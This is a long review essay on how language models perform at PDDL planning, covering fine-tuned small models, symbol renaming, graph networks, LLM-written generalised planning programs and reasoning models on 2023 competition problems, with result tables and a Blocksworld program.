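The team took ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 4,000 problems for each. A classical planner called Probe solved them, and VAL checked every plan. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on four-fifths of these 40,000 examples and kept the rest for validation. The input contained the domain file and the problem file, so the model was given the rules even when the domain was new.

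After three passes through the training data, the model gave valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the ten training domains. The two held-out domains were Rover, in which vehicles collect samples, take images and send back data, and Briefcase, in which objects are moved between places in a briefcase. The model solved none of the 250 problems in either domain. For each domain, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1.2%.

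The model failed differently from CodeT5, which had mixed up actions and objects from different domains in the 2023 test. This model wrote correct PDDL, gave each action the right kinds of objects and broke preconditions fairly rarely, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. This description comes from reading the plans, and the paper gives no counts, so we don't know how many were legal from start to finish. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's model with state reasoning had also written legal plans that missed the goal in new domains.

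### Three changes to the training

Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants of the model. The table gives the percentage of valid plans, with 100 test problems in each training domain.

| Domain | Standard | Renamed | Compact plans | Validator rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
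| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| **Average** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the renamed variant, a program replaced the names of all actions, predicates, objects and types with codes such as a_0, p_3 and o_7. It chose new codes for each problem, so a code that meant "drive" in one problem could mean "load" in the next. The chance of renaming rose from zero for the first training example to 100% for the last, and the test problems were renamed too. This model was therefore trained on renamed problems, whereas GPT-4 was tested on Mystery Blocksworld without such training. The 71.4% shows how well a model can learn to plan without stable or meaningful names, not how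 well it plans when familiar names are suddenly replaced.

The team interprets the 11.5-point drop as a sign that the model relies on names, but most of the drop comes from Maintenance, which fell from 98% to zero. The average across the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and Blocksworld improved. A fall to exactly zero looks more like one mistake repeated in every plan than a general loss of ability, and analysing the failed Maintenance plans could settle this.

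The compact format removes the timestamps, brackets and end marker from each plan, and a program restores them before VAL checks it. The average is again misleading, because Blocksworld and Floor-tile account for the whole drop, while the average of the other eight domains rose slightly, from 79.9% to 80.6%. Blocksworld was also unstable in the standard version, at 96% after one pass through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three. The team trained each version only once, so the 4% may partly reflect when training happened to stop. I hesitate to conclude from these two variants that the model generally depends heavily on surface form.

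The last variant used VAL's validation result as a reward. It started from the compact version after one pass, when 51.9% of its plans were valid, and reached 80.1% after half a pass of reinforcement learning. The model wrote three plans for each problem, and each plan earned 1 if it was valid, 0.1 if it was legal but missed the goal, −0.1 if an action had a false precondition, and 0 if VAL couldn't parse it.

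Under this scheme, a legal plan that loops earns as much as one that stops a single action short of the goal. The standard version looped without any rewards, so the scheme didn't cause the problem, but it did little to discourage it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, used a reward that also measures progress. If the shortest plan from the start has d₀ actions and the shortest plan from the state the model reached has d actions, progress is roughly

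φ = (d₀ − d) / (d₀ + d).

The three-block instance needs six actions. A model that takes the first two correctly and stops has four left, so φ = 2/10 = 0.2. One that unstacks A and puts it back on B still has six left, so φ = 0. The resulting rewards are −0.18 and −0.20, so the model that made progress gets a slightly higher reward, as it should. In PDDL, Xu and colleagues tested their models only on the four domains used in training, so their results don't show whether such a reward reduces wandering in new ones.

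### Is the model too small?

Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small, the ten domains too few, or the representation wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on model size in *Plan2Evolve*. They tested several Qwen3 models on three robot tasks, with 200 problems each and the available actions listed in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, including models the team fine-tuned on other tasks.

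| Model | Prepare experiment | Reorganise room | Assemble machine parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 12 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on plans only | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explained plans | 42 | 17 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 19 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on explained plans | 41 | 22 | 43 |
| Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model | 84 | 47 | 82 |

Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned, solved no problems here before fine-tuning, even though its answers averaged about 7,000 tokens. It apparently had little ability to plan in unfamiliar domains. Fine-tuning didn't create that ability, since the fine-tuned model scored zero on Rover and Briefcase. We can't infer from this result how the same training would affect a model that already had some of the ability, such as the much larger general models that can solve problems in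 domains they know only from the prompt.

But size isn't the whole explanation. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's model had 7 billion parameters and trained on eight domains, yet it scored zero in new ones after ordinary fine-tuning. Size seems to matter less in domains used for training, where Xu and colleagues' models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, had success rates between 70.5% and 76.0%. A direct test would be to fine-tune a small and a large model on the same ten domains and measure both on new domains before and after.

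### Are ten domains too few?

*Plan2Evolve* trains a model on domains that the model itself wrote. Given a demonstration of a task, the model writes a PDDL domain, and a classical planner solves problems in that domain. The model then generates an English explanation of each plan, which includes why each action helps, checks of the state, other possible actions and why some of them fail. *Plan2Evolve* then fine-tunes the model on the problems, plans and explanations.

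All 5,807 training examples, however, come from variants of Blocksworld, including one in which the robot can also rotate blocks. The three new tasks use similar actions with different objects and surroundings. The gains of 3 to 18 points therefore show that training on one family of domains can help with related tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether training on many different domains helps. Two of the 8-billion-parameter model's three gains are 3 points, which could be due to chance with 200 problems.

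The explanations mattered for some tasks, such as preparing experiments, where the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24% to 16% without them and rose to 42% with them. In machine assembly, plans alone worked just as well. The team calls the explanations crucial, which seems too strong given the machine assembly result. Still, learning only to reproduce plans may be one reason Belcamino and colleagues' model failed in new domains.

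In *AgentGen*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested diversity more directly. They had GPT-4 write 592 PDDL domains, each inspired by a random piece of text. For instance, a question about peanut butter powder led to a domain in which a nutritionist writes a recipe book. The Fast Downward planner solved problems in these domains, producing 7,246 training plans. The test domains were Blocksworld, Gripper, Barman (mixing cocktails) and Tyreworld (changing a tyre). The model chose one action at a time, for at most 30 steps.

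Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 0% to 15.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter version from 56.7% to 58.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 60 problems, which would mean the small model solved nine more problems and the large one solved one more. When the team instead trained the small model on AgentInstruct, a dataset built from six environments, it solved only one problem.

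This is weak evidence that training on hundreds of domains can raise a small model's score above zero. The team chose the best of several saved versions of the model by their scores on these same four domains. Some of the gain may also come from learning to write actions in the test format, since the untrained small model made no progress in Gripper or Barman. AgentInstruct also differs from the new data in much more than the number of environments.

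A cleaner test would fix the total number of examples and vary the number of domains. With 40,000 examples, the number Belcamino and colleagues used, it could compare training on 4,000 problems in each of ten domains with training on 40 in each of a thousand. The generator described in *Reasoning Core* (2026), which makes planning problems in randomised PDDL domains, could supply the data. Outside PDDL, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models to complete tasks with software tools while varying the mix of training data. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks.

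More varied training can also make a small model less accurate. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on artificial worlds with 5 to 20 types of action, keeping the amount of training constant. They tested it on the same 200 questions about five actions that all the worlds shared. The share of next states it predicted correctly fell from 98.7% with 5 action types in training to 47.7% with 20. Adding domains to the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model could therefore lower its success in familiar domains unless it also trained for longer.

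### Predicting the next state

A planner needs to know what each action does, and one can test this separately from the choice of actions. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, did so with a system called EmbedPlan:

1. A language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns a description of the current state and an action into two vectors.
2. A small trained network predicts the vector of the next state from them.
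3. A program compares the prediction with the vectors of 128 real states, one of which is the true next state.

The researchers counted how often the true state was among the five closest. They used nine classical domains and nearly three million transitions.

| What the network had trained on | True state in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| Other transitions from the same problems | 99.7 |
| Other problems from the same domain | 54.6 |
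| Eight other domains | 9.2 |
| One other domain | 6.6 |
| Chance | 3.9 |

Training on eight domains instead of one hardly helped. The best transfer between single domains was 22.3%, from Ferry to Logistics, which both involve carrying things between locations.

The scores in new domains are even worse than they look, because guessing that the state doesn't change would probably have beaten the trained network there by a wide margin. In the same-problem test, that guess put the true state in the top five 73.7% of the time in three domains, because the wrong candidates came from the whole domain and most looked quite different. The wrong candidates in the new-domain tests also came from the whole domain.

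Shlomi and colleagues attribute the limit to how the language model represents states. An action changes only a few facts in a long description, so the vector representing that description barely moves. With one of the language models, reordering the facts moved the vector 1.13 times as far as taking an action did. When the researchers replaced the language-model vectors with counts of short letter sequences, the same network scored 79.4% on unseen problems in three domains, up from 56.8%.

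This explains the difficulty with new problems better than the failure in new domains, because the comparison of representations covered only new problems. The researchers suggest that the failure in new domains may occur because the vectors reflect wording more than the role each fact plays, or because the network learns the effects of one domain's actions too specifically, but they don't separate these causes. A third possibility is that the network lacks necessary information. Shlomi and colleagues describe the input as the problem, its goal, the current facts and the action. If it doesn't include the rules, the network can only guess what an unfamiliar action does from its name, whereas Belcamino and colleagues' model could read the rules.

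### GADAR: describing actions by their roles

Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) achieved transfer to new domains with *GADAR*, a graph neural network rather than a language model. It represents a problem as points joined by links and passes information along the links. In each state, it ranks the possible actions, and a program carries out the highest-ranked legal one without any search.

The team trained the model on seven domains and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each of the eight had been the test domain. Test problems were up to ten times as large as those in training. To find out what made transfer possible, they compared three versions that differ in how they describe a domain.

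The simplest version, Union, gives every predicate and action from the training domains its own slot in the network's input, so it cannot represent unfamiliar ones. GADAR-Bind ignores names and represents each predicate by its role, meaning which actions require it, make it true or make it false. It also links the objects of each legal action to the preconditions they satisfy. Full GADAR adds a "chain layer", which directly links two actions if one makes true a fact that the other needs. Full GADAR also marks objects that could achieve part of the goal in one action and estimates how many actions separate each type of action from the goal.

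In Blocksworld, picking up a block makes "holding" true, and "stack" needs that fact, so the pick-up action is linked to "stack". The goal of the three-block instance consists of "on" facts, which only "stack" makes true, so "stack" gets distance 0. The other three actions get distance 1 because each supplies something that "stack" needs. In Miconic, letting a passenger board the lift makes it possible to let them out, just as picking up a ball in Gripper makes it possible to drop it. A network that has learned to use this pattern in one domain can recognise it in another, whatever the names are.

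The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in each domain. The random column shows the results of a program that picks legal actions at random under the same conditions, and the last column gives the average for the versions of GADAR whose training included that domain.

| Held-out domain | Random | GADAR-Bind | GADAR | GADAR, domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 1.0 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
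| Gripper | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Visitall | 6.0 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Grid | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 0 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 0 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| **Average** | **3.3** | **0.6** | **22.6** | **58.3** |

Union solved no test problems in any held-out domain, although it averaged 58.9% in domains it had trained on. GADAR-Bind had the complete rules but still did worse than random choice. Performance improved greatly only when the graph directly encoded how one action prepares for another and how close each is to the goal.

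Belcamino and colleagues' model also had the complete rules and mostly followed them, but its actions didn't move toward the goal. Removing names didn't help it, and it wasn't enough for GADAR-Bind either. GADAR trained on fewer than 1,600 problems from seven domains, so ten domains and 40,000 examples are enough for some kinds of learner. They may still be too few for a language model, which would have to learn from text the links that GADAR's designers built in.

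The ablations can't separate the contributions of the chain links, the marks for immediate effects and the goal information, because Mangannavar and colleagues added all three in one step. Some of the gain may come from taking any action that immediately achieves part of the goal. The team also ran each configuration only once.

GADAR had help that the language model lacked. It received the new state after every action, could take up to 500 steps, and tried another of its proposals when it returned to a state it had already visited. This help alone can solve easy problems. On small Rovers problems, random choice solved 15.2% and GADAR 16.1%, so GADAR's training added almost nothing there. On large ones, GADAR solved 19.6% and random choice 5.2%. Belcamino and colleagues' model scored zero on Rover, but it wrote each plan in one pass and had no program to get it out of loops. Running that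 model one action at a time under GADAR's conditions would show how much of the gap comes from this help.

Ignoring names can also hurt performance. In Logistics, loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so GADAR may be unable to distinguish them, even though often only one of them helps. When Logistics was part of the training data, GADAR solved 2.7% of its problems, while Union, which keeps the names, solved 18.6%. Similar structure doesn't guarantee transfer either. Gripper shares its pick-up-and-drop pattern with Miconic, yet GADAR solved only 6.0% of Gripper problems when Gripper was held out of training.

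A language model can also avoid the difficulty by leaving the search to a classical planner. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Coalson and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide which of 21 specialised agents should work next on a PDDL description, which a planner then solves. They held out four of the eleven domains, and success in those four was within about 5 to 8 points of the rate in the training domains. The largest drops were in domains with misleading names, including Mystery Blocksworld. The trained model had to recognise what was wrong with a description, while the planner, which works in any domain, found the plan.

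## Language models that write one program for a whole domain

In most of the experiments so far, a language model wrote a new plan for every instance. A model can instead write a generalised plan as a program that takes any instance of a domain and returns a plan for it. The model then writes only one program per domain, and an ordinary computer runs it to produce the plans.

### A program for Blocksworld

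The following Python program carries out the unstack-and-rebuild routine. It reads the starting state and the goal as lists of facts, such as `("on", "A", "B")` for A on B.

```
def get_plan(objects, init, goal):
    below  = {f[1]: f[2] for f in init if f[0] == "on"}
    target = {f[1]: f[2] for f in goal if f[0] == "on"}
    plan = []
    while below:       # take the towers apart
        x = next(b for b in below if b not in below.values())
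        plan += [f"(unstack {x} {below[x]})", f"(put-down {x})"]
        del below[x]
    while target:      # build the goal towers
        x = next(b for b in target if target[b] not in target)
        plan += [f"(pick-up {x})", f"(stack {x} {target[x]})"]
        del target[x]
    return plan
```

In the three-block instance from the first section, only A sits on another block, so the first loop unstacks it and puts it down. The second loop starts with C, because C belongs on B and B doesn't have to be on another block. It can stack A only after C is in place. The result is the same six-action plan as before.

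The program works for any number of blocks if the hand starts empty and the goal only describes possible towers. Every tower has a top block, so the first loop always finds a block it can unstack, and each pass leaves one fewer block stacked on another. In the second loop, the lowest unplaced block of a goal tower always belongs on a block that is already in position. Both blocks are clear at that point, so the two actions are legal, and no later action undoes them. A plan for 20 blocks can have 76 actions, but the model writes the same few lines of code as for three blocks.

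### GPT-4 in seven domains

Silver and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could write such programs. They gave it the domain file and two training problems, and then took it through four steps:

1. GPT-4 summarises the domain in words.
2. It proposes a strategy. The prompt states that a simple strategy without search exists, because GPT-4 often proposed a search program when the researchers left this out.
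3. It writes the strategy as a Python function.
4. A program runs the function on the training problems, of which there are at most ten. If one fails, GPT-4 receives the Python error, a notice that the function ran for too long, a report of a badly written action, or VAL's advice on the invalid plan. It can correct the code up to four times.

Three of the domains are less familiar than the others. In Delivery, a robot takes newspapers from a home base to other locations. In Forest, a hiker crosses a grid with hills and water. In Heavy, which the researchers invented, items go into a box from heaviest to lightest. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over ten conversations per domain.

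| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in test | Full method | No debugging | No meaningful names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9–17 | 70–100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Forest | 64–100 | 100–144 | 100 | 62 | 11 |
| Gripper | 20–30 | 60–80 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Ferry | 13–20 | 30–50 | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Heavy | 3–10 | 100–250 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Spanner | 9–15 | 30–60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 6–30 | 11–150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

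In nearly every conversation, GPT-4's program either solved all the training and test problems or failed on both sets. The 90% in Delivery therefore means that about nine programs in ten worked. Unlike with the fine-tuned models, success on small problems was a good guide to success on large ones, so a user can start again until a program passes the training problems. The best of the ten programs for each domain solved every test problem in six domains, and 7% of them in Miconic.

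In most successful conversations, only the two problems in the prompt led to corrections, so two problems were usually enough to write and repair a program. The other training problems still served as a check. Fine-tuning usually took thousands of problems.

In both Spanner and Miconic, GPT-4 failed by missing a fact that the domain file doesn't state and that has to be inferred from the example problems. In Spanner, a man walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and uses each one to tighten a single nut. GPT-4 kept assuming that he could walk back. This version of Miconic has several buildings, each with its own lift, and GPT-4 often treated them as a single building. A correct program therefore depends on regularities in the instances as well as on the rules.

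PG3, an older method that uses no language model, searches for programs in a restricted language. It solved every test problem in six domains but none in Heavy, because its language can't express "heaviest of all". GPT-4 didn't have this limit because it could write any Python code.

### Correcting the strategy before the code

If the strategy is wrong, debugging the code may not help. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the strategy first. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline in ordinary language, and then follows it to write plans for six small problems. VAL checks these plans. If one fails, the model must identify which part of the outline caused the failure and why before revising it. In Logistics, for example, the model found that one outline omitted unloading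 the package from the truck before loading it onto the aeroplane. The check can wrongly fail a correct outline if the model makes a mistake while following it.

The model also explains each error in its code before correcting it, and it can start over with up to five new programs. The table compares the average success rate of this method over 17 domains with that of the better of two versions of Silver and colleagues' method.

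| Model | Earlier method | With strategy refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 44 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68 | 82 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. On Blocksworld, which a program of about a dozen lines can solve, the refined method averaged 6% or 7% with GPT-4o and 100% with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek programs cost about 11 cents each to generate. A standard search planner with the same 45-second limit per problem solved more problems overall (95%), but the best DeepSeek programs were faster on 97% of the problems that both solved.

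### GenePlan: selecting programs for shorter plans

A program that solves every instance can still produce needlessly long plans. One of GPT-4's Gripper programs carries the balls one at a time, although the robot has two grippers. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Transport, some programs produced plans up to 100 times as long as a classical planner's. The programs sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

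*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) optimises plan length. The system keeps a population of ten programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on five to ten training problems, with a large penalty for failures. It gives GPT-4o a few of the programs with their scores and errors, and GPT-4o writes a new one that combines or changes them. Once GPT-4o has written ten new programs, the system keeps the best ten of the twenty. It repeats this process for ten generations.

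The quality score is the length of the best known plan divided by the length of the program's plan. The best score is 1, and an unsolved problem gets 0. The table compares GenePlan with a single program that GPT-4o wrote using Silver and colleagues' method, and with Fast Downward, which had 30 minutes per problem to find good plans.

| Domain | Single program | GenePlan | Fast Downward | GenePlan's cost |
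|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $1.26 |
| Forest | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.89 | $1.67 |
| Ferry | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $1.62 |
| Gripper | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | $2.02 |
| Miconic | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | $2.25 |
| Delivery | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.70 | $1.11 |
| Research (new) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.00 | $2.81 |
| Trading (new) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | $1.83 |

GenePlan's programs solved all 30 test problems in every domain, including the two that the team invented. The paper reports averages of 0.64, 0.91 and 0.93, and a mean cost of $1.82 per domain. The improvement depended on the scores. When every program received the same score, the average fell to about 0.56, below that of a single program.

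GenePlan took about eleven minutes on average to write a program, and running the program took half a second per problem. Including the time to write the program, GenePlan becomes faster overall than Fast Downward after two problems in Trading, but only after about 355 in Forest, where Fast Downward needs less than three seconds per problem.

### Programs from meaningless names

When Murray and colleagues replaced all the names with labels such as "action1" and "predicate1", GenePlan solved no problems in any of the eight domains. In Silver and colleagues' earlier experiment, removing the names was almost as damaging, though a few programs still worked perfectly.

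Stein and colleagues tested whether names have to be familiar to help the model, or only meaningful. They gave the seven original domains new "costumes", such as turning Ferry into a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's average success rate was 76% with both the original names and the costumes, but 35% with meaningless labels. The costumed domains were new to the model, so it can't simply have recalled programs by their names. It may still have recognised a familiar delivery problem, since the squirrel does much the same job as the ferry.

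GPT-4o wrote working programs from meaningless labels in Stein and colleagues' experiment, so GenePlan's zeros do not reflect a general limit. GenePlan may have failed because its prompt for new programs contains the domain file and earlier programs, but no example problem. The GenePlan paper lists no cost or running time for these runs, so it is unclear how many programs the system tried.

The strongest evidence that models don't need meaningful names comes from Chen and colleagues. They kept the best of up to 30 programs from three models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each program chooses one legal action at a time. With meaningless symbols, the selected programs still solved all 90 test problems in each of Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but did significantly worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. Selection probably helped, because even if only one attempt in ten works, 30 independent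 attempts will include a working program 96% of the time. Meaningless names may therefore make correct programs rarer without preventing models from writing them.

### Every size, but not every instance

Stein and colleagues read the programs that had solved all their test problems and concluded that these would solve any problem the domain's instance generator could produce, at any size. The programs broke easily on problems outside that range. The Ferry programs fail if a car starts on board. The Miconic programs fail if the floors don't have names like "f1-b0", because the code uses the name to identify the building, so renaming objects can be enough to break a program.

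Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, found such a gap by experiment. One of Stein and colleagues' Satellite programs solved at least 80% of ordinary instances at every size, but far fewer when every satellite started with an instrument switched on. None of the problems used to debug the program had started that way.

A proof makes these assumptions explicit. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and prove that each program solves every valid instance. The user has to define "valid", for example by ruling out Blocksworld towers that form a circle. GPT-5.6-Sol proved 12 of 13 programs correct, including the one for Blocksworld. Writing a program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes. The model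 found no proof for its Transport program, though the program solved all the easy and medium test problems. The researchers supplied strategies from the earlier work, corrected where necessary, so the result shows that a model can implement a strategy and prove it correct, but not whether it can discover one.

### Does the model generalise, or only the program?

Arguably, the program generalises here rather than the model, since a computer runs it on each new instance without GPT-4's involvement and doesn't lose count in the loops. A model can evidently fail to carry out a correct procedure reliably even when the procedure is in its prompt. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 the unstack-and-rebuild routine this way, its success still fell steeply as the towers grew.

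The model still had to find the procedure. CodeT5's symbol table also moved the work to a program, but people wrote that program. GPT-4 wrote its own from two examples. In Heavy, those examples had at most ten objects, while the test problems had at least 100. Heavy, Research and Trading were also new domains, and fine-tuned models mostly scored zero on new domains. The models here are much larger than the fine-tuned ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing programs, but the results show that a model can work out a general method from unfamiliar rules.

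The reply seems to me the stronger of the two if the claim is about finding a method rather than executing it. The set-up also accounts for some of the success. The prompt revealed that a simple strategy existed, and GPT-4's success in Delivery fell from 90% to 10% without debugging.

### Domains without a simple routine

Some domains have no simple strategy. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. GenePlan wrote a search program for Sokoban that solved none of the problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them. Chen and colleagues' programs solved all the test problems in six of ten domains but none in Sokoban or in Floortile, where robots paint a floor. GPT-4 correctly answered that Sokoban has no simple strategy, but it did not say the same of Slitherlink, a logic puzzle for which this is also true. Silver and colleagues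 suspect that it was repeating a well-known fact about Sokoban.

A program that scores states may suit such domains better than one that writes plans. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a scoring program, called a heuristic, for each of the same ten domains. Each heuristic was meant to let a planner reach the goal by always moving to a state with a lower score. Whenever a heuristic failed on a training problem, the model received the exact state where no move lowered the score and wrote a new version.

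The heuristics passed all the training problems after an average of 3.4 versions per domain, though Sokoban took about nine and Floortile eight. The final versions led to the goal without search on nearly all the test problems, most of which were much larger than the training problems.

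## Reasoning models on competition problems, with and without meaningful names

A planner still had to find the plan when using the scoring programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Corrêa and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and six other models to write out every action of the plan themselves. Each model attempted every problem twice, once with the ordinary names and once with random strings in their place.

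### Eight domains and 360 new problems

The researchers generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have read them during training. The problems have the same ranges of sizes as the competition's own test problems. The new problems are much harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions.

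The prompt contained the domain file, the problem, and a short checklist (for instance, every action must apply in the state where the plan takes it). It also included one solved example each from Gripper and Logistics, neither of which is among the eight test domains. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program or check its plan. VAL then checked each plan.

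Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three classical planners the team ran on the same problems. It had won the 2023 competition's track for planners that don't have to find a shortest plan. In the table, the number before each slash is for ordinary names and the number after it is for random strings. Maidu has only one number because renaming doesn't affect it.

| Domain | Size of the problems | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
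|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5–477 blocks | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | 4–284 children | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | 12–899 tiles | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | 1–29 rovers | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 1–78 boxes | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
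| Spanner | 1–474 spanners | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| **Total, out of 360** | | **234** | **157 / 93** | **205 / 152** | **245 / 231** |

### Results with the ordinary names

GPT-3.5 solved no problems, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205, about as many as the planner LAMA (204). Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233.

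Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems, but its lead of 11 over Maidu depends on the choice of domains. It solved 36 more than Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, and 25 fewer in the other six domains combined. The domain totals imply that Gemini solved at least 45 problems that Maidu did not, and Maidu at least 34 that Gemini did not. Two equally good planners would produce a split that uneven about one time in four, so the totals show that Gemini is roughly level with Maidu, not that it is better.

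Gemini did best in domains where a plan repeats one short routine, such as making and serving sandwiches in Childsnack or collecting spanners and tightening nuts in Spanner. This didn't hold in every domain. Miconic also has an easy routine, but Gemini solved 36 of its 45 problems while Maidu solved them all. In Floortile, where the generalised programs of Chen and colleagues had all failed, Gemini was slightly ahead of Maidu.

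A planner's score is not an upper limit on what can be solved. In Blocksworld, the planner Maidu solved only 29 of the 45 problems, although the unstack-and-rebuild routine solves all of them. Gemini's written reasoning often follows that routine, so the model seems to have known the method or worked it out. The 11 problems it failed may have been too long for it to carry out the method without a mistake.

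Several plans nonetheless had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729. To have an even chance of completing a plan of that length, a model would need about a 99.96% chance of getting each step right. The paper doesn't break down its totals for each domain by size, so we can't tell at what size each model started to fail.

### What a plan costs

The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds on the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, more than a hundred times as much. Corrêa and colleagues say that energy use and running time also differ by orders of magnitude, but they don't report measurements of either. Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of Gemini and GPT-5, so outsiders can't make the same memory comparison for those models.

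A model that writes one program per domain doesn't have to be run on every problem. Corrêa keeps a *leaderboard* for one version of this, in which a language model writes a heuristic for each domain and a simple planner uses it to search. With GPT-5's heuristics, the planner solved 450 of 720 problems (62.5%) from the same eight domains. GPT-5 solved 56.9% when it wrote the plans itself, but on a different set of problems, so the comparison is rough.

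The heuristics did much better in Blocksworld (88% against 47%) and Miconic (100% against 78%), where plans get very long. Writing the plans directly worked better in Spanner (100% against 76%) and Childsnack (84% against 68%). For each of the eight domains, the researchers picked the best of 25 heuristics by its results on training problems, which makes 200 programs in total.

### Results with random names

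Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems after renaming, a drop of 6%. The drop was 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop is much smaller than that of GPT-4, which failed almost completely on Mystery Blocksworld in 2023, or that of Qwen 2.5-72B, for which Debnath and colleagues measured a drop of about 41% on far easier problems.

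Stronger models don't always lose fewer problems to renaming. GPT-5 solved 44 more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary names, but it lost 53 to renaming, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 19. Google's training may make its models less dependent on names.

Results from single attempts also vary by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner problems. It's hard to see why random names would help, so we can infer little from a change of a few problems within one domain.

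Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its success on the renamed problems partly by writing considerably more reasoning, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. With meaningful names, the model apparently needs less reasoning and makes fewer errors, and a stricter token limit might have made the loss from renaming larger.

### When the model recognises the domain

Random names leave a domain's rules intact, so a model may still recognise the domain. In Sokoban, for example, something moves around a grid and can push other things but not pull them, and few other domains work like that. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed problems and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

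Success in these four domains may come from matching the rules to a familiar domain rather than from planning with unfamiliar rules. QwQ-32B similarly recognised Blocksworld when one set of random strings replaced its names.

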